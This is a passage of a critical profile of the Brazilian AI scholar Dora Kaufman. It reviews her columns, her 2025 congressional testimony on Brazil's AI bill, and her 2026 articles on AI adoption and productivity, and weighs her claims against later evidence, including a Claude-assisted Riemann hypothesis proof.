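In 2025 Kaufman partly blamed the technology industry and the media for the public's belief that human-level AI is imminent, calling their enthusiasm exaggerated and deliberate. One column title states that science fiction is not the only source of AI's dystopian image, but the other sources she had in mind are unconfirmed.

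Kaufman argued that people should reject predictions of a dystopian future, taking her reasoning from the economist Daron Acemoğlu. Acemoğlu holds that AI can increase inequality by replacing workers without creating enough new jobs, or can spread its benefits by making people more capable, and that political and institutional choices will decide which happens. Kaufman returned to the theme in "Between utopias, dystopias and what really matters", an essay for SSIR Brasil (2025).

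Acemoğlu's argument doesn't quite support her conclusion. If the outcome depends on choices, a bad future is as possible as a good one, and a forecast of disaster can be a useful warning even if it never comes true. There is also no reason to assume the truth lies halfway between enthusiasm and fear. For example, someone could overestimate what AI does for a business this year and underestimate what it will do to society in twenty years.

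Kaufman began one column title with the word "Alert" and warned that facial recognition technologies are threatening us. In the interview she distinguished three uses of the technology: detecting that a face is present, classifying the person by traits such as age or sex, and identifying the person. Detection alone reveals little, but identification can end a person's anonymity in public.

Her most alarming title is "Greatest contemporary military threat: lethal autonomous drones", the last piece before Geiger's afterword. Such drones can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Calling them the greatest threat is hard to defend because nuclear weapons can kill far more people in a single attack. The argument would have to be that drones are cheap, easy to mass-produce and available to groups that could never build a nuclear bomb. It is unconfirmed whether Kaufman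 argued this.

The drone warning is consistent with her claim that AI isn't intelligent. A weapon needs only a pattern-recognition system and permission to fire, and the system could be more dangerous because it understands nothing about the people in front of it. This is also the best defense of her middle position, since she could dismiss the idea of machines developing a will of their own and still fear what people would do with them.

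She discussed elections in the same way in the interview. She repeated the AI researcher Gary Marcus's long list of threats to democracy, including mass-produced political disinformation and increasingly realistic fake videos. She then cited the economist Sergei Guriev, who found that AI disinformation had not substantially destabilized democracies in 2024, perhaps because users were more aware and fact-checkers more effective, but who still considered the threat real. One year without serious damage is limited evidence, especially while the tools are improving.

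### Reception

The first known review of *Desmistificando* is a two-page notice by Emir José Suaiden (2022) in the information science journal *Revista Ibero-Americana de Ciência da Informação*. Suaiden is a retired University of Brasília professor and a former head of Brazil's national institute for scientific information. His opinion of the book is unconfirmed.

Magalhães, a master's student in communication at the Pontifical Catholic University of Minas Gerais, reviewed it in the journal *Signos do Consumo* in June 2025. Her abstract is descriptive and broadly favorable. In it, she emphasizes Kaufman's argument that a critical understanding of AI needs people from the humanities as well as the exact sciences, and she does not object to the claim that AI is statistics, although ChatGPT had been out for more than two years. Both reviewers come from the fields that Kaufman most wanted to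 reach, and neither is a computer scientist, so their reviews give little indication of how specialists judged her technical explanations. Sales figures and any reviews of the earlier book are unconfirmed.

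## What is she doing and arguing in 2025 and 2026?

Kaufman now combines her post at PUC-SP with policy work, journalism and public speaking. She is a senior fellow at CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank on international relations, and contributes to *O Globo* and *Valor Econômico*. The titles of her *Época Negócios* columns from 2025 and 2026 are unconfirmed. *Desmistificando* is the book named in her June 2026 *Valor* byline, so she had probably not published a newer one by then.

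Several of her talks have been about creative work. At Rio2C 2025, a creative-industries festival in Rio de Janeiro, she was on a panel about whether AI is women's ally or rival. The Wilson Center lists her as a guest speaker for "AI and Creativity at the Rio Innovation Week", an event whose date is unconfirmed. Her latest known appearance is in *Falas WW #64*, a programme that the advertising trade publication Meio & Mensagem released on October 27, 2026. Its title translates as "Can Brazilian creativity challenge AI?", and its description mentions authorship, artistic and advertising work, and Brazilian culture. Her answer to the title question is unconfirmed, but she had given Congress a blunt opinion on copyright a year earlier.

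### What she told Congress about the AI bill

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, started as a draft by a commission of jurists in 2022, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and it then went to a special committee of the Chamber of Deputies. The committee invited Kaufman to a hearing on September 16, 2025. The hearing's theme was AI systems and the use of AI in public services and critical infrastructure, according to Abinee (2025), an electronics industry association.

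*Informação Técnica*, by the Chamber's legislative consultants Carneiro and Fernandes, summarized what each witness said. Kaufman's main concern was who would enforce the law. The bill makes the data protection authority, ANPD, the "competent authority" in a national system of regulators called SIA. Kaufman read this as giving ANPD real power to decide matters such as risk classification, impact assessments and certification. She thought those tasks required knowledge of the field where the AI is used, and that no central agency could know every field.

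She proposed a different division of work:

- Sector agencies, such as those for health, energy and aviation, would have the final say in their own fields.
- Ministries would regulate sectors that have no agency, and would set up departments for the purpose.
- SIA would only harmonize the rules and share good practice, under a coordinator that its members elect from among themselves every two years.

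In slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados, she named 13 agencies and seven ministries and made training a precondition for both. This is much more specific than her earlier case for state regulation because it names the bodies that would inspect companies.

One problem with the plan is that ministries answer to the government of the day, and Kaufman had told Rodrigues and colleagues that she wanted strategies that would outlast any single government. Sector agencies are also a poor fit for general-purpose models. At the same hearing, Jonathan Goudinho of IBM described a language model that one customer uses in retail and another uses for medical diagnosis. The health agency could regulate the diagnostic use, but it is unclear who would regulate the model itself. The committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, worried that a coordinator without power would be ineffective, although he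 also suggested rotating the agencies on a decision-making council.

One of Kaufman's objections to ANPD on her slides was that most AI applications do not involve personal data, but she gave no source for this. Even if it is true, the applications most likely to violate people's rights, such as credit scoring, hiring and facial recognition, nearly always involve personal data.

Her strongest warning was that Articles 62 to 66, on copyright, could mean the death of generative AI in Brazil as written. The Senate's text requires developers to disclose the protected works they train on and to pay for commercial use. Kaufman wanted the law to assume that training does not infringe copyright and to judge the output instead. She suggested that the responsible bodies look into a collective fund to pay creators and a way for creators to opt out. She also wanted more models trained in Portuguese,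 because systems like ChatGPT do not understand Brazilian culture deeply.

She predicted "death" without estimating what the articles would cost developers. She also saw a paradox in creators using AI tools heavily while opposing AI. But an illustrator can use an image generator and still want payment when a company trains one on her drawings. Ribeiro took up Kaufman's point, saying that the barrier creators were putting up could harm their own work.

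Some of her smaller objections were hard to dispute. She pointed out that the bill uses "AI agent" for the companies that develop, distribute or apply a system, while the industry now uses it for software that acts on its own. Virgílio Almeida, an emeritus professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, raised the same problem, and Ribeiro agreed that the term needed clarifying. Kaufman also noted that the bill refers to a "widely recognized international standard" for labeling synthetic content when none exists.

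She recommended a law based on principles, then ended by asking what separates such a law from a useless one. The question is fair, given her own doubts about lists of ethical principles. Her answer was to specify who enforces the law and to let Congress hold the ministries and agencies to account.

It is too early to know whether her testimony changed the bill. In June 2026, Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reported that Ribeiro was still drafting his report. By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after that year's elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The bill's status since then is unconfirmed.

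### Between utopias and dystopias

Shortly before the hearing, Kaufman published her longest recent essay, "Between utopias, dystopias and what really matters", in *Futuros possíveis* (2025), a special issue of SSIR Brasil that Fundação Itaú sponsored. The issue grew out of the foundation's 15-day study trip to China and South Korea in November 2024, for which Kaufman was one of the specialist advisers.

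She begins with a 1985 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that machines would not think like people, just as airplanes do not fly like birds. She uses the comparison to argue that AI does not need to copy humans to be useful. She then argues, drawing on Judea Pearl, that neural networks don't reason because they lack search, hypotheses and causality. But airplanes fly by a different method from birds. If the comparison holds, a machine could also reason by a different method from people, and what is roughly a list of the human steps it skips would not show that it can't reason.

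The section on definitions is more original. Kaufman compares more than a dozen definitions of AI and finds most of them too general, too dependent on the vague word "intelligence", or unhelpful for separating AI from ordinary statistics. She proposes defining AI by its task instead of its technique, so a system counts as AI when it replaces an action that requires a human decision. This definition would suit a regulator, since a person who is refused a loan has the same complaint whatever software the bank used. But it would also include simple programs that apply fixed rules, which few engineers would call AI.

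Her account of the European definition of AI was out of date. She describes a list of techniques in Annex I of the AI Act, but that list comes from the 2021 proposal, which she consulted in 2022, according to her notes. The final law dropped the list and uses a general definition close to the one in Brazil's bill.

On transparency, she distinguishes between explaining how a system was built and explaining its output. People choose the system's data, variables and goals, and they can explain those choices. The output of a deep neural network is much harder to explain because it depends on a huge number of numerical weights. A law could therefore require a company to account fully for how it built its system, even if nobody can fully explain a particular output.

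The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord worry that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Kaufman dismisses their concern as speculation about future systems and criticizes Ord for relying on a 2016 survey that only 21% of the researchers contacted had answered. The response rate is a weakness, but she wrongly reports that half of the respondents expected human-level AI within 45 years. The survey's combined forecast was a 50% chance within that time. Ord's case also depends much less on the survey than on the difficulty of controlling a system more capable than its makers, which she doesn't discuss.

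She considers the danger to democracy more immediate. She cites Democracy Index figures showing that 45.4% of the world's population lives in some kind of democracy and only 7.8% in a full one, and an international survey in which 40% of people said they trust the media. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, she argues that citizens can disagree about policy only if they share some facts, and that algorithms now show each user a different version of those facts.

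None of those figures measures the effect of AI. Kaufman acknowledges that American media fragmented before the digital era, so low trust may have other causes. In 2020 she and Santaella also argued that personalization is less individual than it sounds, because the software groups people with similar behavior. Groups with separate facts could still harm democracy, but that is a weaker claim than saying each user has a separate reality.

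### Why companies fail with AI

In 2026 Kaufman returned to the subject of her early research, the gap between what companies say about a technology and what they do with it. *Barreiras reais para a adoção plena da IA* (Kaufman, 2026), published in *Valor* on February 27, cites a McKinsey survey from November 2025. The survey found that 88% of organizations used AI in at least one function, but about two thirds were still experimenting or running pilots. Only a third had used it in a way that mattered to the business.

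She thinks one underrated cause is that executives treat AI as ordinary software, which a company buys, installs and hands to the IT department. The business then doesn't change, and managers blame the technology for the poor results. This is plausible, and it resembles her 2013 finding that companies ran pilots with little connection to their operations. But the McKinsey figures only show how many companies are stuck, not why. Kaufman also lists high costs and inconsistent, unreliable results as obstacles, so some of those managers may be right to blame the technology.

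In the second half of the article, Kaufman argues that current AI answers from past patterns and cannot use cause and effect to build scenarios, such as what would happen to the profit margin if a manager cut the price by 10% or launched in March instead of October. She adds that it has no embodied experience of the physical world, does not generalize flexibly beyond its training, and lacks intentions.

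She sees some promise in world models. A world model is an AI system's internal representation of how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict the results of actions. For example, a robot could use one to predict that a glass pushed off a table would fall, without having to push it. Kaufman asks whose common sense such models would contain, since cultures, classes and generations see the world differently. She also asks how a manager could trust a simulation whose assumptions are hidden.

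### What the Riemann proof changes

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", published that month in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

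This is strong evidence against Kaufman's claim that current systems do not generalize flexibly to situations outside their training. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so the model had no finished proof to copy. Alpöge did guide the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a statement that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis". A defender of Kaufman could also say that Claude recombined known techniques, but mathematicians build proofs that way too, and if this was pattern recognition, then pattern recognition can produce reasoning of a very high order.

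Her point about causality still holds, but more narrowly. A proof deduces consequences from axioms, and no step requires knowing what a price cut does to customers. Mathematicians often suppose that something false is true to see what follows, but this is logical reasoning, not causal reasoning, even though it resembles counterfactual thinking. The proof therefore doesn't show that Claude can answer the manager's question, but it makes Kaufman's general explanation less convincing, because she partly blamed weak generalization beyond the training data.

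The claim about embodiment still describes language models accurately, since they have no bodies. But it no longer follows that a system needs a body to reason well about abstract subjects. Physical tasks and social situations are a separate question, and a theorem about prime numbers provides little evidence about either.

Her strongest point is about accountability, and Claude's proof does not weaken it. In the February article she wrote that a doctor cannot simply accept an AI recommendation, because the doctor remains responsible for the patient, and that a manager is in the same position when a system recommends closing a product line. Mathematicians could accept the proof without trusting Claude because a computer had checked each step. No program can check a recommendation to close a product line that way, so someone has to understand it well enough to take responsibility for it.

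### Is AI raising productivity?

*A IA não está entregando produtividade* (Kaufman, 2026), published on April 23, takes its title claim, that AI is not delivering productivity, from the economist Daron Acemoğlu. It also draws throughout on his view that institutions decide who gains from a technology. Acemoğlu accepts that official statistics may miss the improvements, as technology companies often argue, but points out that nobody can prove the gains exist without objective measures.

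Kaufman compares Acemoğlu's forecast that AI will add between 0.5% and 1% to GDP over a decade with Goldman Sachs's projection of gains of 1.5% a year. The bank's figure compounds to about 16% over ten years. Citing recent mass layoffs, she doubts the bank's assumptions that most workers exposed to automation would move to other productive activities and that many of those displaced would find new jobs.

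She also cites research from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that projects smaller gains in low-income and lower-middle-income countries because they have fewer knowledge-intensive services, weaker digital infrastructure and less education. The projection doesn't directly cover Brazil, an upper-middle-income country, and Kaufman gives no estimate for it.

Kaufman then suggests, though she admits there is no solid empirical basis for it, that workers may be keeping most of the gains themselves by using generative AI without telling their employers. If so, AI is already making those workers more productive, but their companies' figures don't show it. This is close to the measurement argument that Acemoğlu distrusts. The problem would also partly be who benefits, which is the question Kaufman considers most important.

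She also cites a study by Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and colleagues, who found three ways of working with AI. "Centaurs" keep control and use it selectively, "cyborgs" set the direction and work with it in a continuous, critical dialogue, and "self-automators" hand over most of the control. Kaufman recommends the centaur approach as the best balance between efficiency and human control.

Two later studies of programmers, whose work is unusually easy to count, test the claim in her title. "AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review" (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Developers might have split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, but the reversal rate suggests that they were not simply submitting bad code.

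The other study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, supports Kaufman more. In it, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in "AI boosts worker productivity" in September 2026.

Together, the studies show that "AI is not delivering productivity" is too strong a claim for at least some programmers. A 30% rise in releases is also a real gain. Her more careful statement, that AI has so far had a marginal effect on companies' overall productivity, fits the evidence better, though studies of one occupation can't establish whether it is true of the whole economy. Neither result shows who kept the gains.

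### Literacy for staff, "evangelisation" for managers

In *Liderança na era da IA*, published on June 3, Kaufman (2026) discusses what companies should do about this. She cites a Prosci survey that attributed 63% of the difficulties in adopting AI to human factors rather than technical limits. In a Google Cloud survey, 64% of executives felt an urgent need to adopt generative AI, while more than half said their organizations lacked critical skills. A 2024 survey for Abrasca, an association of Brazilian listed companies, found a large gap in knowledge of AI between managers and IT specialists.

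Prosci sells training in organizational change and Google sells AI, so both have a commercial interest in these conclusions. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the February article, in which the technology's immaturity was a major obstacle. In June Kaufman wrote that adoption is essentially a human challenge, not a technological one.

She recommends two kinds of education. Employees in general need literacy, the ability to use AI systems with judgment, supervise them at each stage and deal with the risks. Senior managers need what she calls "evangelisation", an understanding of how AI works and why it brings uncertainty. She and others developed the two terms at the launch of the "Builders Club", a group for Brazilian AI startups set up by the software company Oracle.

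Kaufman thinks the main thing managers have to understand is the move from deterministic to probabilistic systems. A payroll program returns the same salary every time it receives the same hours and rate. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and usually picks among the likely ones, so it can give two different answers to the same question, and either may be wrong. A company that buys such a system needs to decide how many errors it can tolerate and who will look for them, and to estimate what they will cost. Kaufman wants companies to include those risks whenever they calculate the return on investment.

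"Evangelisation" is an odd name for this, and "literacy" would have suited both groups. Kaufman explains that the word comes from the Greek for "good news" and means spreading a belief with conviction, but the content she describes is mostly caution. A manager who has been converted may be less willing to hear that the system is unsuitable.

Her practical advice is better. She tells managers to start by finding out where AI adds value, and to judge productivity by impact instead of by how many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) their staff use. The gap between coding activity and software releases is a good reason to take that seriously. Supervision at every stage will be harder to keep up, because if developers submit twice as many code changes, their company has twice as many to review.
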